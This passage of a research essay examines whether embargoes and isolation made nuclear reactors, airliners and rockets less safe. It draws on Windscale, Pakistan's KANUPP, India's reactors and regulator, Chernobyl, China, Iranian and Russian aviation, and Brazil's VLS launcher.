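Penney thought that this heating had most likely burst one or more fuel cartridges. The bare uranium then reacted with the air and gave off more heat, and further releases of Wigner energy helped start a fire. He could not rule out that the fire had begun in a cartridge of lithium and magnesium. Lorna Arnold, the British atomic authority's historian, reviewed the papers three decades later and concluded that the exact cause was still unclear.

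Nobody noticed the fire for about two days. On 10 October the temperature was rising when it should have been falling, so the operators turned on the fans to cool the core, which fed the fire. Radiation detectors in the chimney then showed that radioactive material was escaping, and when workers looked into a fuel channel they saw that it was burning.

The general manager had influenza and went home during the emergency. His deputy, Tom Tuohy, who had been nursing his sick family, came in. Tuohy climbed to the top of the pile and looked down through inspection holes. Observers saw a glow at the back of the core at 6.46 that evening, yellow flames at 8.00 and blue ones at 8.30. He judged that about 120 channels were alight. Men tried to push burning cartridges out of the way with steel rods. Around dawn they pumped in carbon dioxide, which had little effect.

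That left water, which could have reacted with the hot metal to produce an explosive gas, or restarted the nuclear reaction. Waiting was dangerous too. Managers had heard that if the graphite got much hotter than 1,200°C, it might release more Wigner energy and set the whole pile alight. On 11 October Tuohy had hoses run into the core. At first nothing happened. He then switched off the fans, and the fire died down. Hampshire attributes this to the fans being off and says the water had failed. Tuohy's fire chief kept the water running for another 30 hours.

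"There's no-one to give you any advice," Tuohy said later, in an interview that Lowry (2017) quotes. He was right, but nobody in the United States had put out such a fire either, so the embargo was not the reason.

### The filters on the chimneys

The piles had filters largely because a few scientists kept raising the issue. Terence Price, a new recruit to Harwell in 1947, worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air carried radioactive material away. The chairman of the design committee told him that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Cockcroft heard about Price's worries shortly before leaving for the United States, and came back convinced that the chimneys needed filters.

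By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, where they formed Windscale's famous square bulges. Hinton's office called them "Cockcroft's follies". Although the McMahon Act was in force when Cockcroft visited the United States, he came back convinced that the piles needed filters. This is the best evidence in this case that contact with the Americans made the piles safer.

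Hampshire says the filters prevented a disaster, but Nuclear Engineering International says they failed to stop two major releases, one blowing north-east and the other south-east over England and on to western Europe. Neither gives a measurement of how much the filters caught. They could trap dust better than vapour, and the main danger was radioactive iodine, which vaporises easily. The iodine settled on pasture and got into milk, and the authorities at first banned milk from 17 nearby farms.

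Penney's inquiry judged it most unlikely that the fire would harm anyone's health. Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* gives a later estimate of 100 to 240 long-term cancer deaths.

### How much of this was the embargo's fault?

The best argument for blaming the embargo is that Britain designed its piles without Hanford's experience of graphite. If the two countries had shared more, the designers might have run the graphite hotter, so that more of the damage repaired itself, or at least installed enough instruments to monitor annealing. Better instruments could have shown the operators on 8 October that parts of the core were still heating up.

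But by 1957 British operators had about seven years' experience of running the piles and had annealed them repeatedly. They did not need American help to write longer instructions or add thermometers. Earlier leaks of radioactive material from the piles were also warnings. One, in early 1957, released strontium-90, and the government covered it up.

David Mosey, who worked on safety in the Canadian nuclear industry, found that the organisation had not clearly defined the safety duties of the chief safety officer, the group medical officer or Windscale's own health physics officer. Penney's report was also very critical of the organisation. These were British failings, because the embargo did not prevent Britain from defining its officers' duties.

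Haste is harder to separate from the embargo. In 1949 Hinton wrote that the urgent need for plutonium "demands that we take risks which are quite abnormal". He worried most about the chemical separation plant, where he was relying on test-tube experiments with milligrams of plutonium and the research was six to twelve months late. He still met his deadline, and Windscale produced its first plutonium metal on 31 March 1952. The same pressure to keep to schedule affected the whole site.

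The embargo probably made the hurry worse, because it forced Britain to do its own research while the date for a bomb stayed fixed. It also strengthened the case for a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued in January 1947 that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Yet in September 1945, almost a year before the McMahon Act, the government began planning to produce plutonium, so it might have been in a hurry even with American help.

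The shortage of skilled people also had several causes. Twelve chemists and five assistants developed the separation process in Canada. British scientists there distrusted government service, and many joined Harwell only because Cockcroft was going to run it. American advisers could have filled some of the gaps, but not all. This evidence comes from the 1940s, so it is a weak guide to staffing in 1957.

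Some of the work went well in isolation. The chemists in Canada avoided the wartime American method of separating plutonium, which had serious drawbacks on a large scale, and developed a more promising process that worked.

The embargo probably made the piles more dangerous, mainly because it kept their designers from learning about graphite sooner. It explains much less of why the operators were so badly prepared in 1957.

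### The secret report and the return of American help

Penney's committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October 1957, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Penney had an interest in the matter because his weapons programme was the customer for Windscale's plutonium. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, still thought the report showed "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness". The atomic authority wanted to publish it in full, but Macmillan refused and kept it even from Hinton, who by then ran the electricity industry.

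One reason was that Macmillan wanted what he called "the great prize", a full exchange of nuclear technology with the United States. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that month, and President Eisenhower's government suddenly felt vulnerable. Macmillan used the moment to seek the exchange, and he feared that a report so critical of British competence would put it at risk.

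In November the government published a shorter account, which blamed poor instruments and errors of judgement by the staff. The full report stayed secret for about thirty years. According to Lowry, officials let the Americans think that Tuohy's men were at fault. Arnold later rejected that version because, in her view, the accident had become inevitable and the men had behaved with great courage. Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* notes that her book contradicts the official account.

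The embargo therefore affected what outsiders could learn about the accident, because Britain hid the report to look like a reliable partner when the embargo was about to end. A country that hopes to regain access to a technology may have as much reason to hide its accidents as one that no longer expects to.

In 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored cooperation on a lasting basis. They later shared devices under it that make weapons safer. The agreement came too late to show whether American advice would have improved the Windscale piles, because both had closed after the fire.

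The main safety reforms were domestic. The government clarified who was responsible for health and safety and set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to license and inspect reactors. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the Windscale piles when the fire broke out, joined the inspectorate in 1960 and became its head in 1976. John Collier, a later chairman of the atomic authority, said that "a new safety culture was born out of the Windscale fire". He was praising his own organisation, but the reforms do support the view that Britain could fix much of what had gone wrong.

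Britain stayed with gas-cooled graphite reactors after the embargo ended. Its next plutonium reactors, which led to its first commercial power stations, used carbon dioxide in a closed circuit, so air no longer blew through the core. Their successor was the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which the government chose over an American water-cooled design in the 1960s. Britain could have bought the American technology by then, but its engineers had spent twenty years developing their own and were convinced that it was better. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* recounts that the economist David Henderson later called the choice one of the British government's biggest policy errors, because of its cost rather than its safety.

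## Did reactors in India, Pakistan and the Soviet Union become less safe in isolation?

Isolation did harm in some nuclear programmes, but in different ways. Britain had its own reactor designers when the United States stopped helping it. When Canada withdrew from Pakistan in 1976, it left a finished reactor that local staff had to keep running alone, with no Pakistani reactor designers to help them. India, which had lost Canadian support in 1974, went on to build reactors like the ones it had bought. The Soviet Union designed its own reactors from the start, and in the worst accident, at Chernobyl, the isolation was within the country. China bought reactors from several countries and let foreign inspectors in.

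### Pakistan's reactor at Karachi

The Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) was a small CANDU, a Canadian type of reactor that runs on natural uranium and uses heavy water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. Canadian General Electric built it under a 1965 contract, and it reached full power in October 1972. Mian (2000) notes in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* that Pakistan had no part in the design and that nearly all the equipment came from abroad. The state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had promised to supply research results, operating experience, and health and safety information for as long as the reactor ran.

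In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Canada then demanded stricter guarantees from its other customers. Pakistan would not open its whole nuclear programme, which included secret weapons work, to international inspectors. In December 1976 Canada cut off Pakistan's supply of fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information (FAS, *Karachi / KANUPP*), and the promised safety information stopped too.

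Two Pakistani insiders, Siddiqui and Qureshi (2005), describe in *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* how the plant's staff coped with the embargo. About 40 percent of the team that had trained in Canada had left for Bangladesh. Those who stayed had fairly complete manuals and a large stock of spare parts, and they learned to make more parts themselves. They loaded the first Pakistani-made fuel in 1980. Electronics were harder because the plant's computers soon became obsolete and the embargo slowed their replacement.

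The reactor ran badly. Its availability, roughly the share of its maximum output it could supply, fell from 53 percent in 1974 to 41 percent in 1976, before the embargo could have had much effect. It then dropped to under 3 percent in 1979 and did not pass 40 percent again until 1986. Siddiqui and Qureshi attribute much of the low output to Karachi's small electricity grid, which became unstable when the plant shut down suddenly. By 2002 the reactor was 30 years old but had run for the equivalent of only 12 years at full power. An idle reactor is safer in some respects, and its parts suffer less radiation damage, so these figures are a better guide to how hard the plant was to run than to how dangerous it was.

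The leaks are more direct evidence. In a reactor, heavy water accumulates radioactive tritium, which workers can breathe in or absorb through the skin. KANUPP lost about 3 percent of its heavy water each year, compared with about 1 percent at Western CANDUs. In early 1989 it spilled 40 tons, almost a third of the total, and had to close for several months. Some of its tritium detectors had never worked properly.

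But Mian also reports that 64 workers took in at least twice the permitted amount of tritium during the plant's first five years, and Canada was still helping for most of that time. The average radiation dose per worker was about a quarter lower in 1977–90 than in 1973–76, though the reactor's availability had fallen by more than half. The embargo cannot have started the leak problem, but a shortage of parts and advice probably made it harder to fix.

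### What the Canadians found when they came back

In the late 1980s KANUPP's staff noticed that one of the reactor's fuel channels was running out of room to expand as it heated up, and they asked Canada for help. Canada kept the embargo but allowed its engineers to work on safety, under an IAEA committee. In 1989 a visiting Canadian team found leaking tubes in the condenser and heat exchangers, a refuelling machine that stuck, a partly or wholly blocked fuel channel, and faulty computers. In 1991 the CANDU Owners Group, an association of companies that run these reactors, agreed to manage a project called Safe Operation of KANUPP. Its members audited radiation protection, examined pipes for corrosion and repeated the original safety analysis with newer methods. In December 1993 Pakistani staff removed a stuck fuel channel under Canadian supervision.

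The operators knew about one hazard, and the foreign mission found more, some of which the operators then corrected. This is good evidence that isolation had made the plant less safe. Siddiqui and Qureshi, who had every reason to stress Pakistan's self-reliance, also say that the mission found many issues beyond the one that prompted it.

The help may also have prolonged the danger. In November 1992 the head of Canada's nuclear regulator advised the foreign ministry that keeping KANUPP running was "imprudent", but Pakistan refused to close it. Martin, a Canadian campaigner, argues in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan* that the reactor would almost certainly have had to shut without Canadian help, because its original pressure tubes were prone to becoming brittle. If so, the help reduced the risk in each year of operation but also kept the reactor running for longer. KANUPP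 closed in 2021 after half a century, according to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC).

Pakistan's next reactor benefited from experience at a similar plant, which KANUPP had lacked. China sold Pakistan a plant at Chashma modelled on one at Qinshan. After inspectors found damaged fasteners inside the Qinshan reactor, engineers delayed Chashma by about a year, mainly to improve the same part before it could fail there.

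### India builds its own

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test and formally ended it in 1976. Other suppliers also restricted their trade. In 1980 the United States stopped supplying fuel for the two American-designed reactors at Tarapur, though France later took over.

India had been preparing to build reactors without foreign help before the embargo. The Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Energy reported in *Nuclear Plant Safety and Spent Fuel Management* (1994) that Indian firms supplied about 55 percent of the first Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan and 75 percent of the second. In 1967 the government started a reactor near Madras as an all-Indian project, with only about 10 percent of the cost in foreign currency. These reactors began as copies of the Canadian CANDU, which Indian engineers gradually modified. At Narora, in an earthquake-prone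 part of Uttar Pradesh, they settled on a standard design with more earthquake protection. Reactors of this line also have two separate fast shutdown systems and one containment building inside another.

Mian's figures, from IAEA records, allow a rough comparison within the CANDU family.

| Reactor | First chain reaction | Contact with the Canadian industry | Lifetime availability to 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
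| Pickering 1, Canada | 1971 | Continuous | 63% |
| KANUPP, Pakistan | 1971 | Cut in 1976 | 29% |
| Rajasthan 1, India | 1972 | Cut from 1974 | 23% |
| Rajasthan 2, India | 1980 | Cut during construction | 46% |
| Wolsong 1, South Korea | 1982 | Continuous | 85% |
| Madras 1, India | 1983 | Cut during construction | 55% |
| Kakrapar 2, India | 1995 | Partly restored from 1989 | 71% |

The isolated reactors did worse than others of the same period. India's later reactors all did better than its first, which suggests that Indian engineers were learning from their own plants, but progress was uneven. Both reactors at Narora, which started in 1989 and 1991, had lower availability than the older pair at Madras. The embargo explains only part of the gap with Wolsong in South Korea, because Wolsong is a larger and later model and South Korea had a better electricity grid.

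### The Narora fire

Early on 31 March 1993, two blades broke off a steam turbine at Narora. The unbalanced machine damaged its seals, and hydrogen and oil escaped and caught fire. The fire cut the electricity to the pumps that cooled the reactor. Water kept circulating because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, an effect engineers had tested when they first started the plant. The reactor shut down safely, nobody was hurt and no radioactive material escaped. Down To Earth's *Narora fire* reports that the staff took two hours to control the fire and another three to put it out, which the regulator called a "severe safety lapse".

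A warning that might have prevented the fire reached India despite the embargo. GEC, the British company that designed the turbine, had seen the same kind of blade fail elsewhere and had sent corrected designs to its Indian partner, BHEL. In *'Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real'*, A. Gopalakrishnan, who headed the regulator from 1993 to 1996, told Outlook that BHEL had urged the plant's operator a couple of years before the fire to replace the blades, and that the operator did nothing.

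The operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation, gave a different account in Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999). It said that GEC had recommended a first inspection after 20,000 operating hours, and that the blades failed after 16,000 because the frequency of the local grid varied so much. Gopalakrishnan answered that the engineers knew the grid was unsteady and should have expected the blades to wear out early. In both accounts, India had received foreign advice, and someone there needed to judge whether it suited Indian conditions.

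The inquiries also recommended separating the plant's electrical cables so that one fire could not disable both a system and its backup. American operators had learned this from a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and had discussed it publicly for years.

### The regulator's list

In 1995 India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) spent nine months going through old safety reviews and compiled a secret list of more than 130 faults. The list drew on some 700 internal documents, according to Outlook's *How safe are our N-reactors*. Gopalakrishnan said that the Department of Atomic Energy, which ran the whole nuclear programme, had identified the same problems in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, and again in 1987. In 1999 the Nuclear Power Corporation replied that 95 of the faults concerned its plants and that it had dealt with 78 of them. Outsiders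 could not check this claim because the department never published the list.

Faults that a department has known about for sixteen years are poor evidence that foreigners withheld the knowledge. Some repairs did depend on foreign help, though. In 1994 India asked the United States to help inspect parts of the Tarapur reactors that were hard to reach. The Americans refused. Gopalakrishnan warned them that they would be morally responsible for an accident, and they replied that India could shut the reactors down. India kept them running. The operator says that it inspected the parts with its own robots and found them safe, while Gopalakrishnan says that it examined at most half of the accessible places.

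The two Canadian reactors in Rajasthan were a similar case. AECL warned the IAEA that a pressure tube could burst there at any time, according to a CTV News report carried by The Globe and Mail. During one shutdown, India replaced the second reactor's tubes and fitted a better emergency cooling system. It had asked for Canadian help with this work too, but its officials said they would do it alone if necessary, even if it took longer. These two cases are the clearest Indian examples of an embargo adding to a risk, though India could also have kept the reactors closed in both.

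### Who controlled the regulator?

The AERB was in a weak position to insist on repairs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power in India* explains that the board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose head also ran the Department of Atomic Energy and whose members included the chairman of the Nuclear Power Corporation. By Gopalakrishnan's count, more than 95 percent of the members of the board's safety committees were engineers from the department.

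Gopalakrishnan gives the example of an unfinished reactor at Kaiga, whose inner concrete dome broke apart during construction. He blamed design errors that the operator's engineers had not checked for and that the AERB had missed because it employed almost no civil engineers. When he appointed independent experts to investigate, he says, the commission's chairman wanted him to withdraw them. In 2000 the department removed the Bhabha research centre, which does weapons work, from the AERB's oversight and let it supervise its own safety. Gopalakrishnan objected in *Undermining Nuclear Safety* (2000).

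In 1994 the parliamentary committee had called the AERB independent and the department's commitment to safety "total", but it relied heavily on the department's own answers. Gopalakrishnan also had an interest in the matter, because he wanted a new law for the regulator. But the reporting lines are documented, and so is the 1995 list, which the operator did not call false. Ramana and Kumar (2014) also conclude in *'One in infinity'* that India's nuclear authorities repeatedly failed to learn from accidents, including those at their own plants.

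The embargo probably made criticism harder, because when a government treats a reactor as the nation's answer to an embargo, an engineer who points out its faults can look disloyal. In its reply to Gopalakrishnan, the Nuclear Power Corporation complained that foreign "vested interests" were running down India's self-reliant achievements, and said that his list had helped them.

### After the 2008 waiver

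In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, exempted India from their ban. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* (2015) says India had been largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years. The exemption let India buy uranium and reactors abroad, and India placed more of its civilian plants under international inspection. An IAEA safety team reviewed two reactors in Rajasthan in 2012. Another reviewed the regulator in 2015 and recommended that India write the AERB's independence into law.

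India took ten more years to give the board a basis in statute, through the SHANTI Act of December 2025, which also opened the industry to private companies. Operators now need a safety authorisation from the AERB as well as a government licence, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition*, points out that the board has depended on the department for staff and must still show that it can act independently. The act came seventeen years after the waiver, which suggests that the embargo was not what kept the regulator weak.

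A 2010 law let operators recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment, which discouraged foreign companies from selling to India. The new act also removes that right unless a contract provides for it, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025*. This should bring in more foreign technology, but it gives suppliers one less reason to be careful. Draft rules from August 2026 would partly offset that by accepting a foreign design only if its home regulator has approved it and a plant of that design is already running, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026).

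### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and cooled its fuel with ordinary water flowing through more than 1,600 separate channels. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, it absorbed fewer, while the graphite kept slowing the rest, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Other effects restrained this feedback at high power but could fail to do so at low power.

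The control rods had a second fault. Operators stop a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons into the core. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below most of the absorbers. As a fully raised rod began to descend, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly increased. This hardly mattered if enough rods were already partly lowered. On the night of the accident, the operators had raised almost all of them to keep the reactor running at low power for a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to descend and the power surged.

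Soviet specialists knew about both faults. In 1975 a fuel channel burst in an RBMK near Leningrad, and the accident showed how unstable the design could be, but staff at other plants did not learn the causes. In 1983 physicists measured the control-rod effect while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designers told the plants they planned to limit how far operators could raise the rods, but never did. Operators were required to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but no one had told them that breaking this rule could make the shutdown system dangerous.

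The people who had this information worked for the same government as the operators who needed it, so no foreign embargo kept it from the control room. The Soviet authorities had hidden nuclear accidents from citizens since the 1950s, and the RBMK was developed from secret reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Hostility from abroad may have encouraged this secrecy, but secrecy also let the ministries avoid admitting mistakes at home.

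Foreign contact might still have helped. Like the Soviet RBMKs, CANDU reactors gain power when their cooling water boils, and Canadian designers had dealt with this by fitting fast shutdown systems. Canadian specialists in fuel channels tried for several years to reach their Soviet counterparts and succeeded only around 1988, according to the CANDU Owners Group reports that Martin reproduces. By then Soviet engineers were adding absorbers to the RBMKs, using more highly enriched fuel and rebuilding the control rods. They could do this so soon because they had understood the faults before the Chernobyl accident.

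Secrecy also misled foreigners. In August 1986 Soviet officials told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame for the Chernobyl accident, and the agency's advisers largely accepted this. In 1992, when the advisers knew more, they revised their account and gave the reactor's design much more weight.

### How operators came to inspect each other

Chernobyl damaged the nuclear industry everywhere, so operators in other countries had a selfish interest in the worst-run plants. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its main tool is peer review, in which engineers from several companies visit a plant, watch the staff at work and compare it with the best practice elsewhere. The IAEA runs similar missions for governments that ask for them. For a new reactor, WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) says that the IAEA's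 visit should ideally take place in the six months before the first fuel goes in.

WANO's reviews are confidential. Jeffrey Ding says in an interview with Schmidt Sciences that the operator of a badly run plant is more willing to share its data if only other operators will see it, and that pressure from those operators seems to work better than public shaming in such industries. The drawback is that the public and foreign governments learn little about which plants are dangerous.

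Peer review reached countries under embargo. India and Pakistan joined the CANDU Owners Group's information exchange in 1989, and seven Canadians visited the Rajasthan plant under WANO's auspices in early 1993, a month before the Narora fire. But India used the exchange less than Pakistan did. In 1991 Pakistan, with one CANDU reactor, requested 92 of the group's reports, while India, with at least five reactors of that type, requested 20. India had its own large research centres and may have needed fewer reports, or it may have been less inclined to ask.

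### China's record

China, by contrast, bought reactors from France, Canada, Russia and the United States, and in 1981 the Americans began helping it build a safety regulator almost from nothing. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that by the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years training at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American laboratories. Many came home to senior posts and introduced American practices.

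Ding finds that China has a "remarkable safety record" in both nuclear power and airlines, and often leads the world on measures of safety. He had expected a worse record because China is a developing country without a free press. The US Federal Aviation Administration held up China as a model when it was helping India make flying safer. Even with foreign contact, the Chinese system remained different from the American one. American airlines encourage pilots and technicians to report mistakes by protecting them from punishment. Chinese staff were afraid to report, so the authorities introduced heavier penalties for keeping quiet. Ding says this led to a similarly rigorous standard of reporting.

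Critics doubt that China's nuclear safety record will last. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, Christopher Ford (2019), then an American assistant secretary of state, said that the industry had grown faster than its regulators could handle and that all three big state companies had cut corners in design and testing. He said one subsidiary had rejected a training programme that would have helped qualify its Hualong-1 reactor. Ford was defending new limits on American nuclear exports and named no accident. In *Leveling Up the Nuclear Trade Playing Field*, Levite and Dalton (2017) raise a narrower doubt, about whether China gives enough priority to safety when it sells reactors to countries with little experience running them.

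The absence of a major nuclear accident in China is only weak evidence that its reactors are safe. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. China's have run for several hundred, so a programme of only average safety would probably have had no such accident either. Routine measures, such as unplanned shutdowns, are more informative, but operators share many of them only in confidence. Airline safety records are also more informative, because airlines fly so often. China's was excellent for over a decade until a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. Three years later the authorities had still not published a full report on the cause.

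In 2018 the United States heavily restricted nuclear exports to China, which ended several joint projects. If contact with foreigners keeps Chinese reactors safe, the effects may take many years to appear, because China already has trained regulators and belongs to WANO.

### Embargo, secrecy and regulation as separate causes

Pakistan's KANUPP reactor is the strongest case against embargoes. Canada withheld specific safety information it had promised, and its engineers found hazards that the isolated staff had missed. Chernobyl is the strongest case for blaming secrecy, because the knowledge its operators lacked existed inside the Soviet Union. In India the engineers usually had the knowledge, but the regulator lacked the power to make the operator act on it. An embargo can worsen secrecy and weak regulation, but both can exist without one, and lifting an embargo does not fix them.

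China's political system resembles the Soviet Union's, but its nuclear safety record is much better, which complicates the common view that closed political systems are bad at safety. China had far more contact with foreign engineers and inspectors, so its record fits the idea that contact improves safety. But China also started later, with safer imported designs and after Chernobyl had raised standards everywhere.

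Four countries are too few to show how much each cause matters. Pakistan was poor and had a single reactor, so the effects of the embargo are hard to separate from those of too little money and experience. There are also almost no examples of an embargoed country with an independent regulator, so it is hard to know whether strong regulation could make up for lost contact. The closest is Pakistan after 2001, when it separated its regulator from the commission that ran the reactors. Most suppliers still refused to sell to it at the time. In 2003 the new regulator let KANUPP run only at limited power until the plant obtained extra valves for its emergency cooling.

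## Does the pattern hold for aircraft, rockets and encryption?

Reactors alone are a narrow basis for a general rule, so this section compares them with Iranian airliners, a Brazilian rocket and South Korean online banking. Iran kept foreign aircraft flying without their makers' help, Brazil built its own rocket, and South Korea built security software that hardly anyone else used. The pattern holds in part, because embargoes withheld something useful in all three cases, but domestic decisions explain most of the danger in Brazil and South Korea. The encryption embargo also weakened the software of the country that imposed it.

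### Iranian airliners

Iran bought its main airliners from the United States before the 1979 revolution. American sanctions then cut off that supply, and from 1995 they covered nearly all trade. They also restricted sales of European aircraft, because exporters need American permission to send Iran any product that gets more than a tenth of its value from controlled American parts.

Besides spare parts, an airline needs the manufacturer's maintenance manuals, which are revised as faults come to light, and its engineers' advice on damage that the manuals don't cover. American and European regulators publish their orders to correct dangerous faults, so Iranian mechanics could learn that a part was unsafe. But the detailed instructions are often in the manufacturer's bulletins, and the mechanics still had to find a replacement part. Iranian airlines bought parts through middlemen and stripped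 them from grounded planes.

American rules allowed case-by-case exceptions for flight safety. In 2014, during the nuclear talks, Boeing used one to sell Iran Air about $120,000 worth of manuals, drawings, charts and data. It was the company's first acknowledged sale to Iran since 1979. The sum was tiny, so politics rather than cost had kept the manuals from Iran Air.

The fleet also grew old. USA Today (2018) gave the average age of an Iranian commercial plane as 20.8 years, against about 11 at the major American airlines. Old planes aren't necessarily dangerous, and American freight companies fly some that are over 30 years old. But they need more parts and more inspections, and sanctions make both difficult.

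### How dangerous was flying in Iran?

The American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2024) counts 217 plane crashes in Iran between 1960 and 2024, and more than 2,000 deaths between 1979 and 2023. These totals are a poor guide to a passenger's risk because they don't account for the number of flights, and the archive behind the death toll also covers military transports. The death toll probably includes the 176 people on a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian missiles shot down in 2020.

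Iranian airlines had five fatal crashes of passenger airliners from 2009 to 2018, on roughly 1.5 to 2 million flights, or about one crash per 350,000 flights. That is about ten times the world rate for 2012–2016, which IATA, the airlines' trade association, puts at one per 3.5 million. Iran's rate of fatal crashes was even higher than the world rate in 2025 for accidents of any kind, including those that killed nobody. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 85 accidents on 38 million flights that year, or about one per 450,000.

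Iran's neighbours are a fairer comparison than the world average, because rich countries with strong regulators make so many of the world's flights. Turkish airlines had one fatal crash of a passenger airliner in the same ten years, on several times as many flights as Iran's. Pakistani airlines had three, on fewer than half as many flights as Iran's, so their record was at least as bad. Pakistan was free to buy Boeings and their parts, which shows that a country can reach Iran's accident rate without sanctions. Turkey's record suggests how much better Iran might have done with good management and access to new planes.

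### Sanctions, old planes or weak oversight?

The Iranian government argued in *ICAO Paradigm Shift Towards Civil Aviation Embargoes*, a paper for ICAO's 41st Assembly, that American embargoes directly affect the safety of civilian passengers. Iran's *Sanctioned Skies* (2024) added that they disrupt air traffic for other countries whose planes cross Iranian airspace. But the head of Iran's regulator once boasted that ICAO inspectors had found Iran better than the world average on seven of eight measures, according to Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards*. Iran has an interest in both claims, but both could be true, because such audits look mostly at laws and procedures and much less at the condition of the planes.

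The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* blames mismanagement and corruption. It was written in response to the helicopter crash that killed President Ebrahim Raisi in May 2024, but that crash is weak evidence for either side. The helicopter was a Bell 212, a model out of production since 1998, but it came down in mountains in bad weather, and Iranian investigators blamed fog.

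The five airliner crashes are better evidence. Three of the planes were Soviet or Ukrainian designs: a Tupolev whose engine broke up, an Ilyushin that ran off a runway, and an Antonov assembled in Iran. American sanctions did not stop Iran from buying parts for these. The fourth was an old American Boeing 727 that crashed in a snowstorm. The fifth, a European-made ATR, had sat idle for about seven years for lack of parts before it returned to service, but investigators mainly blamed the pilots for descending too low among mountains.

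A shortage of Western parts can therefore have contributed directly to at most two of the five crashes. The indirect effect was probably larger, because Iran would have bought fewer second-hand Soviet planes if it could have bought new Boeings. Iran grounded its Tupolevs in 2011. Its passenger airlines had no fatal crash from 2019 to 2024, even though the full American sanctions had returned in 2018.

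In 2016, after the nuclear deal eased sanctions, European regulators inspected Iranian airlines and let most of Iran Air's fleet back into Europe. Later that year they banned Aseman, the Iranian airline whose ATR would crash in 2018, because it had not dealt with safety problems. Both airlines had faced the same sanctions and answered to the same regulator, so the difference must lie largely in how they were run.

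The nuclear deal didn't last long enough to show how new planes would have affected safety. Iran Air ordered 180 from Airbus and Boeing but received only three, along with 13 smaller ATRs, before the United States reimposed sanctions.

### Russia since 2022

Russia entered a similar position much faster. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting their planes there. Russian airlines kept more than 400 planes that they had leased from foreign companies. The government registered these planes in Russia and allowed airlines to take parts from one to repair another. The same year, ICAO declared a significant concern about Russia's safety oversight. Parts still arrived through third countries, and in 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus for repair to Tehran, where mechanics had decades of experience working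 under sanctions.

The expected wave of crashes had not come by August 2025, when Russian airlines had made almost three million flights under the sanctions. At IATA's latest world rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, the expected number was about 0.5. Russian airlines had one fatal crash of an airliner carrying passengers, in July 2025, when an Antonov An-24 crashed near Tynda in the Russian Far East, killing 48 people. The plane was nearly fifty years old and of Soviet design, so it did not depend on Western parts. But sanctions may have kept planes like it in service by making replacements harder to get.

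There were also narrow escapes, such as the Airbus with a hydraulic fault that ran low on fuel in September 2023 and landed in a field in Siberia without any deaths. One crash is too few to show whether Russian flying has become more dangerous. Russia also started with a much younger Western fleet than Iran did, and the manufacturers had recently trained its mechanics. Wear builds up over years, so a good early record does not mean the planes will stay safe.

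### What rocket controls denied Brazil

Brazil designed its own satellite launcher, the VLS, although its engineers had learned a good deal abroad. NASA trained Brazilian launch crews in the 1960s, Canada's Black Brant rocket was the model for an early Brazilian one, and the first manager of the VLS had spent years working on French rockets. In 1978 France offered to develop a launcher and three satellites for Brazil. The Brazilians thought the price was too high and did not want French companies to do most of the work, so the next year they proposed to build their own.

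They made that choice eight years before the creation of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which India later lost access to Russian engine technology. The regime covers satellite launchers because the same rocket can carry a warhead. A Brazilian diplomatic cable held by the Wilson Center (1992) reports that a new American control list included the VLS and two of its smaller Sonda predecessors.

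Guidance equipment was especially hard to get. Furniss reported in the trade magazine Flight International that an air force colonel who managed the VLS said the programme had been forced to buy some parts on the black market. The programme also bought technology from Russia, France, Italy and Germany, and even parts from the United States. Furniss says the controls dramatically slowed the rocket's development. The controls cannot explain all of the delay, because the first launch was originally due in 1985, two years before the regime existed.

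Brazil also found substitutes at home. Brazilian companies developed a steel for rocket casings that cost a fifth as much as the imported kind, according to the official inquiry into the later accident, the Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório da Investigação do Acidente Ocorrido com o VLS-1 V03* (2004). Brazil joined the regime in 1995, but the US government continued to discourage help for its launcher.

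### The explosion at Alcântara

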